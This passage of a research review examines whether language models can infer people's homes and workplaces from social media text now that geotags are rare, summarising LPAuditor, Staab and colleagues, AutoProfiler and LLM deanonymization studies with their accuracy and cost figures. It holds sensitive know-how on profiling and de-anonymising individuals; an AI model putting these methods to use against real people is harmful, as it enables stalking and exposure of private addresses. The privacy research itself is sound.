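The effect on home inference was just as large. Drakonakis and colleagues reran LPAuditor on the test groups, using only tweets posted at least four weeks after the new apps came out, by which time many people had updated. The program recovered 68 of the 926 homes it had previously found among the heavy geotaggers (7.34%) and 62 of 969 among the lighter ones (6.39%).

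Most of the loss came from people who stopped publishing coordinates. Only 155 of the 1,004 heavy geotaggers and 116 of the 1,043 lighter ones still published any. Among those who did, LPAuditor found the homes of 44% and 53% respectively, so even they had become harder to locate. The later tweets covered only about a year and a half, so the shorter period may explain some of the decline. Even so, if the full history exposed at most a fifth of the sample, the later tweets would expose little more than 1%.

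### What platforms publish in 2026

In June 2019 Twitter announced that it was removing the option to attach precise coordinates, except through its updated camera. *Changes in Twitter geolocations* (Kruspe, Rode-Hasinger and colleagues, 2021) examined almost 26 million tweets from one week in August 2021. Only 6% of the tweets with any location data had coordinates. The paper gives the share of all tweets with location data as 1–2% in one passage and 0.06% in another. The smaller figure may be the share of all tweets with coordinates, since 6% of 1% is 0.06%.

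Most of those remaining coordinates came from Instagram posts that users had shared to Twitter, and they marked a point within the place the user had tagged, not the user's position. Instagram lets people tag a place anywhere in the world, so someone at home in Leeds who tags a beach in Portugal gets the coordinates of the beach. Kruspe and colleagues point out that this was already true before 2019, so some older research that treated every pair of coordinates as a phone's position was wrong about much of its data. LPAuditor avoided the problem by excluding tweets from Instagram.

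X (formerly Twitter) still allows exact coordinates in a few cases. According to X's *Post location FAQs*, location is off by default, and a user who turns it on normally attaches only a place tag. A post includes the phone's exact position if the user takes a photo or video with the in-app camera and turns on the option to tag it. X says very old versions of the app also attach the exact position. Kruspe and colleagues could not get the camera option to work in 2021, so posts tagged this way may be rarer than the help pages suggest.

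Users could once also publish coordinates through other companies' apps. Under the rules that X updated in October 2026, an app that posts for a user through X's current interface can attach a place but not coordinates. X still warns in its FAQ that these apps may publish a precise location, but that warning looks out of date.

Instagram publishes the places that users tag, but said in 2022 that it does not share people's precise location with others (quoted in Snopes, 2022). In August 2025, it introduced a map in the United States (Meta, *New Instagram Features to Help You Connect*, 2025). Users can opt in to showing friends where they last opened the app, but that location doesn't become part of a public post. Whether or not they opt in, the map shows their tagged posts, reels and stories to their followers for 24 hours, which makes a place tag easier to notice but no more exact.

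Photo files are a separate source of coordinates, and services differ in whether they let viewers see them. Consumer Reports' *How a Photo's Hidden 'Exif' Data Exposes Your Personal Information*, which seems to date from late 2019, found that Flickr kept the data in a photo's file by default and let others download it, while Craigslist, Facebook, Imgur, Instagram, Twitter and WhatsApp withheld it from viewers. These settings may have changed since. X's current guide to posting photos doesn't mention file data, but it says the app may suggest a place tag based on where the user took the photo. If the user accepts the tag, the photo's location can still appear on the post as a place name.

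### How far the old results apply to new posts

LPAuditor's method would presumably work as well in 2026 as it did in 2016 on anyone who published enough coordinates. But hardly any new posts on X or Instagram contain them, and those that do are unlikely to come from people's homes. A success rate of 92% among selected geotaggers is therefore a very poor guide to the risk for someone who opened an account last year.

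Place tags are a poor substitute for coordinates for finding someone's home. In the tweets that Kruspe and colleagues studied, the most common tag was a whole city, and only 1–2% of tags were for somewhere as specific as a shop or landmark. Private flats don't usually have their own tags. Workplaces may be easier to find, since a barista who often tags their café has named their workplace. Drakonakis and colleagues left studying the risk from place tags to future work.

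About 6% of the tweets in the 2021 sample named a location in their text, far more than had a geotag of any kind.

### Old posts and copies of them

People now publish fewer new coordinates, but X keeps the exact location with an old post for as long as the post exists, and programs can still retrieve it through X's interface. Someone who tagged a city in 2013 may still have their home's coordinates online. About 93% of the homes that LPAuditor found depended on tweets from before or shortly after the 2015 change, which is why Drakonakis and colleagues urged Twitter to delete the historical data.

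X users can delete the location data from all their past posts at once, but X warns that this may not remove it from search results or from copies that other companies hold. X's rules require developers to update their copies when a user deletes a location, and forbid them to use location data separately from the post it belongs to. These rules are unlikely to stop someone who saved a collection of posts years ago and no longer needs access to X.

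Old coordinates become less useful as people move. Of the 1,004 heavy geotaggers in LPAuditor's test group, 286 tweeted from more than one home, some because they had moved and others because they also posted from a parent's house. A stalker may no longer find someone at an address from 2014, but can still use it to identify the person behind a pseudonymous account, because old address records show who lived there at the time.

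## The case that language models recover the same facts from text

Few new posts carry coordinates, but almost all contain text. If a language model can infer where people live and work from what they write, it can do so for far more people than LPAuditor could, and the decline of geotags protects hardly anyone.

People seldom give their address in public posts, but they use local slang, complain about their commute and mention going to the town's annual festival. Each of these details can narrow down where they live. A human reader recognises only the clues from places they know, whereas a large model's training data include descriptions of local customs from almost everywhere.

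### Clues that name no place

The best-known example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of the question. An invented commenter complains about always getting stuck at a nasty intersection on the way to work, "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commenter lived in Melbourne, because the hook turn (a right turn from the left-hand lane) is particularly common there.

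The study's other examples are also invented but resemble real comments. One commenter explains how to save money on a zone ticket when travelling near Stanley Park, which points to Vancouver. Another describes being pushed around some ancient ruins as a baby and adds that half of them are now in the British Museum, which points to Athens.

Such clues can be better evidence than a place name of where someone lives, because a person who gets stuck at the same intersection every morning probably lives and works within commuting distance of it.

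Programs could infer locations from text before today's language models existed, but unlike a general-purpose model, they needed training data collected for the task. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* describes a 2018 system by Harrigian that predicted the home city of Reddit users from their words, the forums they posted in and the times of their posts. To train it, Harrigian first assembled a set of users who had stated where they lived, in phrases such as "I live in".

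### The first large test

Staab and colleagues sampled 520 Reddit profiles from users of 381 forums where people tend to reveal personal details, such as forums for particular cities and professions. The profiles contained 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, or about 11 each. Two of the researchers read them all and recorded whatever they could infer about eight attributes: location, place of birth, age, sex, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty.

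Nine language models then had to infer the same attributes from the comments alone, without forum names or web search. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct for 85.5% of all attributes and 86.2% of locations, and one of its first three guesses was correct for 95.2% of all attributes. Larger models generally did better. In Meta's Llama 2 family, the smallest model got 51% of the attributes right and the largest got 66%. All nine models are several generations old, so a current model would presumably do at least as well on the same comments.

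The comments had been public for years, so the models might have memorised them during training. Staab and colleagues checked this by giving most of the models the beginnings of longer comments to complete. The models reproduced little beyond well-known jokes, links and stock passages, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

The readers needed about 112 hours for the 520 profiles, or 13 minutes each. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes in total and cost about $20, or four cents per profile. It was about 240 times faster than the readers and, at a wage of $20 an hour for them, about 100 times cheaper. But GPT-4 ran eight requests in parallel, and it would have been only about 30 times faster than the readers if it had run them one at a time. The readers also spent some of their time rating every answer.

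Even so, the model's low cost matters more for privacy than a few points of accuracy. An investigator who must spend 13 minutes of skilled work on each person will look only at people already of interest, but at four cents per person they can run the model on everyone who posts in a forum.

### Which answers counted as correct

Staab and colleagues told the readers to record the most exact place they could infer. A city name was enough if it also identified the state and country, and the readers could add a district or street if the comments revealed one. A model's answer counted as wrong if it was less specific than the readers' label, so "Ohio" was wrong when the label was Cleveland. A more specific answer counted as correct if it lay within the labelled place. "London" was therefore correct when the label was the United Kingdom, even if the person lived in Leeds.

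The level of detail required therefore varied from person to person, and the 86.2% combines people whom the readers had placed in a city with others they had placed only in a country. None of the labels in the published examples is more specific than a town or city, whereas LPAuditor had to identify the building.

The study did not test workplaces. GPT-4 inferred 71.6% of occupations correctly, but knowing that someone is a teacher does not identify the school.

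The 86.2% also doesn't refer to all 520 people. The readers inferred a location for 251 of them and were at least quite certain about 232. GPT-4's score corresponds to 200 correct answers among those 232:

$$\frac{200}{232} \approx 86.2\% \qquad \frac{200}{520} \approx 38.5\%$$

The second figure is a minimum for the study's coverage, because GPT-4 could also have been right about some of the other 288 people. Its precision is unknown, because none of those 288 had a reliable label to check a guess against. A model that names a city for everyone would score just as well on the 232 as one that abstains when it has too little evidence.

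The readers gave 71 of the 232 locations the lowest difficulty rating, which means that the author had stated the place outright. Even if GPT-4 got all 71 right, it must have got at least 129 of the remaining 161 right, or 80%. This is the strongest evidence in the study that text is enough, at least to find a city.

The results by difficulty also support the idea that knowledge of the world makes the difference. Staab and colleagues reported that GPT-4's accuracy for five attributes combined, including location, was 77.9% at level 3, where a reader has to reason from the clues, and 84.2% at level 4, where a reader usually has to look something up, such as where a local drink comes from. The model could often supply such facts without a search. It also inferred many of the 51 attributes that the readers could determine only from a forum's name.

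The readers inferred their labels, and nobody asked the Reddit users where they lived. When both readers labelled the same attribute with reasonable certainty, they agreed in 222 of 246 cases. GPT-4 matched their label in 92.7% of those 222 cases, so some of its apparent errors were probably the readers' mistakes. The study could also count a wrong answer as correct. If someone moved away from Houston but still writes like a local, the readers and the model may both answer Houston.

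There is some evidence that the words of a post can help narrow down its location within a known city. *A Social Data-Driven System for Identifying Estate-related Events and Topics* (2025) describes a model that chose the right place out of 9,666 for 69.1% of posts from Singapore. But the model was trained for this task, used other information besides text, and located individual posts, not homes.

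### Collecting clues from hundreds of posts

Someone who has written 800 comments has had many more chances to mention a local tram than someone who has written 11. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system built to profile people with long posting histories. Its four cooperating agents read a person's posts in small batches, extract personal facts and resolve contradictions between those facts.

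Du and colleagues tested the system on three groups but measured its accuracy on location only for invented people. These came from SynthPAI, a data set in which language models played 300 fictional users with assigned ages, cities and jobs, and wrote comments in character. The comments don't state these details explicitly, so a system must rely on subtler clues such as dialect and cultural references. The table shows the share of locations that two methods inferred correctly with three models.

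| Method | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over all comments, as in Staab and colleagues | 80.0% | 71.2% | 84.5% |
| AutoProfiler | 88.1% | 92.5% | 89.7% |

A commercial tool that searches the wording itself for personal information found only 29.5% of the locations, so most of the evidence must have been in the context, as the text view predicts. Reading in batches and reconciling the results added 5 to 21 percentage points, with the smallest gain for the newest model.

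These figures probably overstate how well the system would do on real people. A model prompted to write like someone from Zurich will tend to mention things that other models also associate with Zurich, while a real resident may write mainly about something unrelated to the city, such as video games.

The test on real Reddit users can't settle this. It covered 250 very active people with an average of 857 posts and comments over five months, and AutoProfiler extracted an average of 86 facts about each. Two researchers checked a random 1,000 of these facts and agreed with every one that the system had scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. But they did not know who the users were, so they could only judge whether the posts supported a fact. The third group was 220 Twitter users with public identities, so inferences about them could be checked against outside information. GPT-4 inferred between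 86% and 90% of their attributes correctly, depending on the type of user, but there is no separate figure for location.

Du and colleagues also tried to match some of the Reddit users to LinkedIn profiles by hand. People with more comments were easier to narrow down:

- With fewer than 300 comments, AutoProfiler inferred about 28 attributes per person, and 88 LinkedIn profiles still fitted.
- With more than 800 comments, it inferred about 99 attributes, and only 10 profiles fitted.

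Each of these groups had only five people, but the trend across seven groups is clear, and the results are an example of large-scale cross-post leakage.

For each of the ten most identifiable users, at most five profiles matched, and for one user only one did. The inferred location helped in nine of the ten cases and the inferred employer in three. Nobody confirmed that any match was the right person. The three employers are still interesting because LPAuditor missed almost half of the workplaces it looked for, whereas text can sometimes name a workplace outright. However, a large company may have offices in many cities.

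AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds to profile one Twitter user, a task that takes a person about an hour. Each profile cost $0.59 with GPT-4, much more than the four cents in the earlier study but still cheap enough to profile thousands of people.

### From a pseudonym to a person

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can find out who is behind an account. None of its experiments scored a location, but a correct match can reveal one indirectly. A LinkedIn profile usually names its owner's employer and often a city, so someone who links it to a pseudonymous account can learn both, even if the account's posts mention neither.

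In the main experiment, the researchers collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had an account on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tested whether a system of language models could find each person's account among about 89,000. The researchers could check the answers because these people had publicly connected their two accounts themselves, but people who do so may also be easier to identify than people who hide the connection.

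The system found 45.1% of the accounts when it was set to answer only at high confidence, so that 99% of its matches were correct. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1% at the same precision. Such lists leave out most of what a person has written, and the comparison suggests that much of the identifying information is in the text they leave out.

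Two further experiments used Reddit comments. In one, Lermen and colleagues split the histories of 5,000 users into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and the system searched for each user's later part among 10,000 candidates. It reconnected the two parts for about a third of the users, again at 99% precision. In the other, the system had only people's opinions about films and matched 2.8% of users. The rate rose with the number of films, from 1.2% for people who had discussed one film in both places to 17.0% for those who had discussed ten or more.

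The researchers also gave an agent access to web search and asked it to identify 338 Hacker News users by name. It identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and abstained in nearly all the other cases, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. It identified only nine of 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice. Many of their comments were about generic software topics and didn't mention an employer or a project. Because the agent could search the web, these results support the view that tools supply what the text lacks at least as much as the view that the text is enough.

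Location was one of the clues in these experiments. When Lermen and colleagues removed identifiers, they kept the names of cities, institutions and local businesses, reasoning that searching for a café would not identify its customers. They did not measure how much the matches depended on these clues.

The study adds a second way to get from text to a home or workplace. A model that links accounts finds the writer's name from their writing, and someone can then look up the address in any records that exist under that name. Krumm worked in the opposite direction, from an address to a name. Linking accounts may be more promising for workplaces, because it doesn't depend on whether someone posts from the office or writes about it.

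### Models that fetch the posts themselves

In most of these experiments, the models received text that researchers had already collected. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, instead gave models with web access only an X username and tested whether they could infer the user's age, gender, socioeconomic status and political orientation, but not location.

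The researchers set up 48 test accounts, all but 27 of which X suspended, and also used the accounts of 1,384 people who took part in a 2018 survey. Three models could retrieve posts, replies, biographies and profile pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, the two models tested on the survey participants, were right more than half the time on every attribute, except for o3 on politics. These results are less impressive than they sound because, for example, always choosing the 25-to-64 age group, one of four, would probably also have been right more than half the time. The median age in the original survey sample was 33.

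Only the name and profile picture were still visible for the suspended accounts, but the models were about as accurate on gender and politics as they were for accounts whose posts they could read. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model inferred it from the posts. For location, a similar shortcut would be to guess a country from someone's surname.

The study adds to the text view by removing a practical obstacle to profiling. If a model can collect the posts as well as read them, a person who wants to profile someone needs neither programming skills nor access to a platform's data interface.

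### How LPAuditor's researchers used text

An older study by Drakonakis and colleagues supports the text view, though they did not set out to argue for it. To test LPAuditor, they needed to know people's true homes and workplaces, and two researchers established these by reading the tweets.

They first searched for phrases such as "I'm home" and "at the office", then read every tweet in the clusters where these phrases occurred. If a cluster contained only indirect references to being at home or at work, they required at least two. They also read the tweets in each person's ten largest clusters, in case there was a second home or workplace. They worked independently and dropped the few people on whom they disagreed. The work took more than six weeks.

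The researchers trusted the text more than the coordinates and times when labelling. If LPAuditor chose one cluster as the home and the tweets pointed to another, they counted the program as wrong. A language model can also easily recognise that someone who has just taken a shower is probably at home, and it could read the tweets in a fraction of the time the researchers needed.

Reading the text of posts would help most with workplaces. LPAuditor labeled Ines's gym as her office, but a program that read her posts would correct the error if she wrote "new personal best on the rower" at one place and "budget meeting ran over again" at the other. For people who publish coordinates, such a program could probably find many of the workplaces that LPAuditor missed.

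The researchers' high rate of agreement came from a selected group of users, however. They started with people who wrote things like "I'm home" and ended up with 2,047 of the 15,851 users in the two groups they drew on. Their later check of 100 randomly chosen users is a better guide. Those users' tweets were clear enough to judge the home in 89 cases and the workplace in 75, so text is evidently good evidence for labelling even when users aren't selected for what they wrote.

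Workplaces were harder to establish from text as well. Of the 2,047 people whose homes the researchers had identified, only 390 (19%) had tweets that also identified a workplace. This may understate what text can reveal, because the researchers looked for tweets sent from the workplace itself. People also complain about their jobs at home, and a model reading all their posts could infer an employer from those complaints.

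The more serious limitation is that the coordinates had already sorted each person's posts by place before anyone read a tweet. Ines has 27 posts from her home, and if one of them says "home at last", all 27 can be labelled as posts from home, including the ones about the loaf, the cat and the boiler. Without coordinates, a model would have to work out from the content of the other 26 posts that they came from the same place.

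Coordinates also helped when the text was ambiguous. If two clusters both looked like a home, the researchers compared when the person had posted from each, which could reveal a move. They also checked the distance between the clusters. A second "home" in another city often turned out to be the parents' house, where the person had spent a few days over the holidays. Someone reading the same tweets without a map might have combined clues from both houses and described a single home that doesn't exist.

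Nor did the researchers have to locate anything from the text, because LPAuditor had already assigned a postal address to most of the clusters.

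## The case that text cannot replace coordinates

Without coordinates, a model has to work out where a home is from the text alone. Drakonakis and colleagues wrote in 2019 that earlier attempts to infer homes from what people tweeted, or from indirect evidence such as their friends, had produced only very coarse locations.

The view that text cannot replace coordinates rests on limits of this kind, which researchers have mostly described in older programs. None of the works discussed below makes the whole argument about language models. Together, though, they support the prediction that a model reading posts without coordinates will often find the right city but seldom the right building.

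### Being in a place and mentioning it

A coordinate shows where a phone was when its owner posted, while a place name in the text shows only that the author had some reason to mention it. Place tags without coordinates have the same weakness, as Drakonakis and colleagues point out.

Place names in the text of a post are harder still to interpret. According to *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026), a post may name several places, such as the start of a journey, its destination or a place used for comparison. For example, a post that reads "Cheaper than Bristol and only an hour from York" names two cities, but its author is in neither.

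Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025), in *Not in My Backyard*, ran into this problem when they studied how people write about homelessness in ten American cities. They wanted to know where the authors of posts on X lived, but only 81 of the 16,472 posts they collected had GPS coordinates. Their program therefore starts with the location in a user's profile. If that is missing or too vague, it looks for three kinds of evidence in the user's posts:

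- Place tags: it takes the place the user tagged most often and gives the answer high confidence.
- Other people: it checks the profile locations of people the user mentions or replies to, and accepts a location that comes up at least twice, with medium confidence.
- Names in the text: it accepts a place only if the software that detects names was more than 90% sure of it and the user mentioned it at least twice. Even then, the answer gets low confidence.

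Karr and colleagues are strict about place names because users may discuss places where they don't live, which leads to a high rate of false positives. The program ranks place names above only one other source, a guess based on where a user's followers and followed accounts are located.

The program gave a location for about 80% of users in the 2025 data, but names in the text contributed little. All three kinds of evidence from posts together located 14.2% of users, compared with 34.2% for profiles and 32.1% for followers and followed accounts. These figures include users whose assigned location was wrong.

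This is weaker evidence against language models than it may seem. The ranking is a rule that Karr and colleagues built into the program, not an error rate they measured. Software that only detects names also can't distinguish "I miss Lisbon" from "I live in Lisbon", which a language model usually can.

Harrigian (2018), in *Geocoding Without Geotags*, expected better language understanding to help. To find Reddit users with known homes, Harrigian extracted place names from answers to questions such as "Where do you live?" Harrigian excluded replies to those answers, which often named places for other reasons, and comments containing words such as "born" or "moving". In a random sample of 500 labels, 17 were still wrong, seven of them because the user had named a place that was not their home. That share is very small, but these people were mostly answering a direct question about where they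 lived. It would presumably be much higher in ordinary conversation.

Models can now handle many of these cases, but they can only recover information that the text contains. "Leeds was freezing this morning" could come from a resident, a visitor or someone who has just phoned their mother there. A coordinate would at least show whether the author was in Leeds.

### Where people spend time and what they write about

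A person's coordinates accumulate at home whatever the posts are about, so they are a rough sample of where that person spends time.

Place names in posts probably reflect notable events more than daily routine. People have little reason to tell their followers where they are on an ordinary day, but they do mention a trip, a concert or a move. This is an inference, not a measured result, but it fits the finding by Tasse and colleagues that people tag unusual places more than routine ones. Many posts also contain no place name. On Reddit, only a small fraction mention a location explicitly, according to *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*.

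Suppose Ines had turned off geotagging before writing her 60 posts. The 27 she wrote at home are still about bread, her cat and the boiler. None names her street, and only one names her city. She also wrote six posts during a long weekend in Lisbon, and all six name Lisbon. Counting posts by coordinates put her home far ahead of every other place, but a program that counts place names instead would get six for Lisbon and one for her own city.

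A language model would probably recognise the Lisbon posts as a holiday. That would leave only one mention of her city, and the model could infer almost nothing about where she lives from the 27 posts that were the best evidence for her home.

*You Are Where You Tweet* (Cheng, Caverlee and Lee, 2010), an early attempt to locate Twitter users from their words alone, gave further reasons why people write about places where they don't live. New Yorkers may post about a basketball game in Los Angeles or an earthquake in Haiti, and people who travel may have ties to more than one place.

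Collecting more posts doesn't necessarily correct a wrong location inferred from text. Small errors in a phone's position tend to cancel out over many visits to the same place. But a New Yorker who supports a Los Angeles team will probably keep mentioning Los Angeles, so a program that counts place names would give the wrong city a higher probability as posts accumulate.

### Names and descriptions that fit many places

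Unlike a pair of coordinates, a place name can refer to several places. Cheng and colleagues found three American cities called Anderson, four called Arlington and six called Madison. They used such a name only if the user had also given the state.

Context resolves many of these cases. Harrigian's program placed "Scarborough" in Canada when it appeared in a forum about Ontario, and in England when it appeared in a British one. Even so, eight of the 17 wrong labels in Harrigian's sample occurred because a mapping service returned the wrong place for an ambiguous name. Places that share a name are especially hard to tell apart when they are in the same region, such as Kansas City, Missouri, and Kansas City, Kansas.

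A language model that reads the surrounding posts should resolve most ambiguous place names, but it may not be able to narrow a city down to a building. Leeds, for example, contains hundreds of thousands of homes. To choose among them, the model would have to rely on descriptions, such as Piet's bakery and tram.

Two studies tested models on descriptions written to say where something was. *Large Multi-modal Model Cartographic Map Comprehension for Textual Locality Georeferencing* (2025) used descriptions of places where people had collected specimens. Working from the text with web access, ChatGPT was wrong by an average of 10.9 kilometres. It put 64% of the sites within 10 kilometres of the right position but only 8% within one kilometre. Without web access, its average error was 156 kilometres. The test probably covered only about 25 sites, since all the percentages are multiples of four.

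*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) is more favourable to the models. It compared them with a human analyst who used mapping software to locate 43 land grants from their written descriptions. Even the weaker models often came closer than the analyst. The models evidently read the descriptions well, but the study measured errors in kilometres, and one of its measures of success was how often an answer fell within 10 kilometres.

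An error of that size is much too large to find a home. Drakonakis and colleagues considered even a postcode area too coarse, noting that the average one in Los Angeles covers 14.66 square kilometres and has more than 37,000 residents. A circle with a radius of 10 kilometres would cover about 21 such areas:

$$\frac{\pi \times 10^2}{14.66} \approx 21$$

At the same density, about 800,000 people would live inside it.

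These studies are an imperfect guide to social media posts. Piet isn't trying to tell anyone where his flat is, which should make it harder to locate from his posts. But a city street has more shops, stops and landmarks to mention than a rural collection site does, and a model has probably read more about them.

### What programs achieved before language models

The early work on Twitter and Reddit shows how much location information there is in word choice alone. Cheng and colleagues took 130,689 Twitter users who had listed an American city in their profiles and counted how often people in each city used each word. To locate another user, their program combined the counts for all the words in that person's tweets:

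$$p(\text{city} \mid \text{tweets}) = \sum_{w} p(\text{city} \mid w)\,p(w)$$

Here $p(\text{city} \mid w)$ is the probability that someone who used the word $w$ was in that city, and $p(w)$ is how common the word is overall. The program chose the city with the highest total.

Cheng and colleagues tested a method that estimates users' locations from the words in their tweets. The test covered about 5,100 users who had each posted more than 1,000 tweets and given their coordinates in their profiles. The method placed only 10% of them within 100 miles of the right location. Most words are about equally common everywhere, and they obscured the few that indicated a location.

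The researchers then kept only "local" words, which people use often in one area and less often further away. To identify them, they modelled how likely people were to use a word at a distance $d$ from its centre:

$$C d^{-\alpha}$$

$C$ measures how common the word is at its centre, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly its use declines with distance. For "automobile", with a centre about 200 miles south of Detroit, $\alpha$ was 1.89. In the model, doubling the distance from that centre reduces the word's use by almost three quarters. For "tortilla", $\alpha$ was 1.04, so doubling the distance only about halves the word's use.

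Keeping only local words raised the share of users placed within 100 miles of their actual location to 50%. But even a good local word indicates only a region. The centre the researchers calculated for "redsox", the name of Boston's baseball team, was in the Atlantic, 50 miles east of the city.

Harrigian adapted this method to Reddit in 2018, using up to 1,000 comments per person. The table compares the results for users in the United States.

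| Study | Evidence | Within 100 miles | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | All words | 10% | 1,773 miles |
| Cheng and colleagues | Local words | 50% | 539 miles |
| Cheng and colleagues | Local words, plus their use in nearby areas | 51% | 536 miles |
| Harrigian | Words | 36% | 602 miles |
| Harrigian | Words and posting hours | 36% | 580 miles |
| Harrigian | Words, posting hours and forums | 45% | 502 miles |

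The averages are large partly because some guesses were on the wrong side of the country. Cheng and colleagues' best version placed nearly 30% of users within 10 miles of their actual location. Harrigian's model had a median error of 157 miles in the United States and 266 miles worldwide. Much of the improvement on Reddit came from the forums people used, which reveal something about them that they may never write in a comment.

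Some older methods could estimate where in a city a post came from, but they relied on coordinates. *Geo-Semantic-Parsing* (2025) describes two that compared posts without geotags to similar posts with them. Another predicted where a user's latest post came from, successfully for 60% of the people studied, using earlier geotags from the user and the user's contacts. These methods used text to extend coordinates to more posts, and would have had nothing to compare with if nobody had published any coordinates.

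All these distances measure the performance of older programs, so they don't show what a current model can do. A program that counts words could learn that "hook turn" points to Melbourne only if enough people from Melbourne had used the phrase in its training data. GPT-4 could already link the phrase to Melbourne. The test by Staab and colleagues used different people and a different scoring method, but the older programs seem unlikely to have come close to GPT-4's results.

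The newer results don't refute the prediction about buildings, however, because a model can be far better than earlier models at finding the right city and still be unable to find the street. Cheng and colleagues set out to find cities, and the published examples from Staab and colleagues are no more specific than a town or city.

### What models know about neighbourhoods

To locate someone more precisely than their city from text alone, a model needs to connect small details of their life with particular neighbourhoods. In *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of knowledge, whether models can predict how a neighbourhood's residents move around.

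The study covered 8,756 census block groups, which are small US census areas, in and around Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco. The models received a profile of each area, including income, residents' ages and access to public transport. They then predicted whether residents' movements were low, medium or high on one of eight measures, such as the distance they travelled or the variety of their routes. Abrar and colleagues obtained the correct answers from about 977,000 phones tracked in 2021.

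The best language model results averaged 0.435, meaning that 43.5% of the answers were correct. Conventional classifiers trained on areas from the same data averaged 0.580, and random guessing would score 0.333. The language models therefore achieved about two fifths of the classifiers' improvement over chance:

$$\frac{0.435 - 0.333}{0.580 - 0.333} \approx 0.41$$

Abrar and colleagues expected the language models to do worse than the classifiers, because the classifiers had learned from thousands of correct answers and the language models had seen none. The language models scored highest on how widely people travel (around 0.50) and lowest on how varied their routes are (0.342). The researchers suggest that route variety depends on individual routines, which a neighbourhood profile doesn't capture.

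Some of the models' output also looked more like a stereotype than information about particular cities. Gemma 3 27B, the best model on most measures, usually gave a feature the same effect everywhere. For example, whenever its output showed a clear pattern, it associated a larger Asian population with more movement. In the phone data, the relationship was negative in 27 of 28 cases after controlling for other features.

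The study shows little about whether a model can locate an individual. The models received no posts and did not have to find anyone. They also predicted residents' movements from their neighbourhood, whereas finding a home means inferring the neighbourhood from a person's remarks. A model could be bad at predicting how far a district's residents travel and still correctly identify which tram runs through it.

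The results do count against guessing someone's neighbourhood from a general description of their routine, such as long drives and few outings. Even the trained classifiers, choosing among only three options, were wrong 42% of the time, so the link between neighbourhoods and movement is weak. A better model could probably improve on 0.435 (newer ones have replaced the GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested here), but it would still struggle to pick one neighbourhood out of thousands from such a description.

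### What several clues can do together

Defenders of the text view can reply that a model can combine several posts to locate someone. Each of Piet's remarks fits many streets, but together they may narrow the possibilities to a few.

Suppose an analyst knows which city Piet lives in and that it has 5,000 streets. One street in ten has a tram line, one in five has a bakery, and one in fifty has a Thursday market, which Piet also complains about. If these features were independent of one another, the number of streets with all three would be:

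$$5{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{50} = 2$$

In practice, more than two streets would remain, because trams, bakeries and markets tend to be in the same busy parts of a city. A mistake can also eliminate the right street. If the market is outside the hospital where Piet works, an analyst who assumes it is near his home will search the wrong streets. The analyst also needs to know which streets have bakeries. A model that can't look this up would have to remember it from training, and few texts list bakeries by street.

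In an older study, Cheng and colleagues followed their program's guesses for one user in Salt Lake City. After 10 tweets its top guess was Chicago, after 300 it was Salt Lake City, and after 500 Salt Lake City was well ahead of every alternative. For 79% of all users, at least one of the program's top five guesses was within 100 miles, so a little extra evidence could have made a large difference.

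But having more tweets per user improved accuracy only modestly across all the test users. With 100 tweets each, the average error was 670 miles, and the estimate was within 100 miles for more than 40% of users. With at least 1,000 tweets each, the average error was 539 miles, and the share within 100 miles was about 50%. Cheng and colleagues suspected that some people are inherently hard to locate because they write only about global topics. A language model can infer more from each post, but not much from posts that contain no local clues.

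A model may not need to find the building to expose someone, though. Golle and Partridge's results suggest that the districts where someone lives and works can together leave only a small group of candidates, so it matters how well a model can infer both homes and workplaces.

### Whether text reveals workplaces more easily than homes

Coordinates reveal homes much more easily than workplaces, but the reverse might be true of text. People rarely publish their home address, but many name their employer, and an employer's address is usually public. If Ines mentions the small museum where she works, anyone can find it on a map, even if she has never posted from there.

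There are reasons to doubt this hypothesis. A nurse who names a large hospital group may work at any of its sites, and a bank employee may work from home. People who complain about their jobs may also avoid naming their employer but feel free to complain about their street.

Drakonakis and colleagues identified far more homes than workplaces from the tweets they read, but this is not good evidence against the reversal. They looked for workplaces only among people whose homes they had already identified, so they could not have found more workplaces than homes. Someone who often tweeted about the office but never wrote "I'm home" would not have been counted.

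The language model studies by Staab, Lermen, Alizadeh and their respective colleagues can't settle the question either, because none of them scored workplace locations.

The answer may also depend on how precisely the model has to locate someone. To find the right city, it can use everything a person writes about local life, which would usually reveal the city of their home at least as well as that of their workplace. To find the right building, it needs a publicly known address, which a museum has but a private flat does not. A fair test would therefore have to score homes and workplaces separately for the same people, down to the building, because a city-level score could miss the reversal completely.

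## The case that images, tools and metadata fill the gap

Piet's second analyst knew about a bakery and a tram but not which city they were in. Suppose Piet had also posted a photo of the view from his window and the analyst had a map. The photo might show the bakery's name, and the map would show which bakeries of that name have a tram outside. On the third view, the analyst failed only because they had nothing but text. An agent that can see images and consult public sources should be able to recover much of what coordinates would have revealed.

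Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that privacy research on language models has concentrated too heavily on what models memorise in training. They say a model can also expose someone by inferring a fact from material that looks harmless, such as a location from an anonymous photograph, or by collecting facts that are public but scattered. In their example of collecting, a commercial research agent found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's code, where almost nobody would look.

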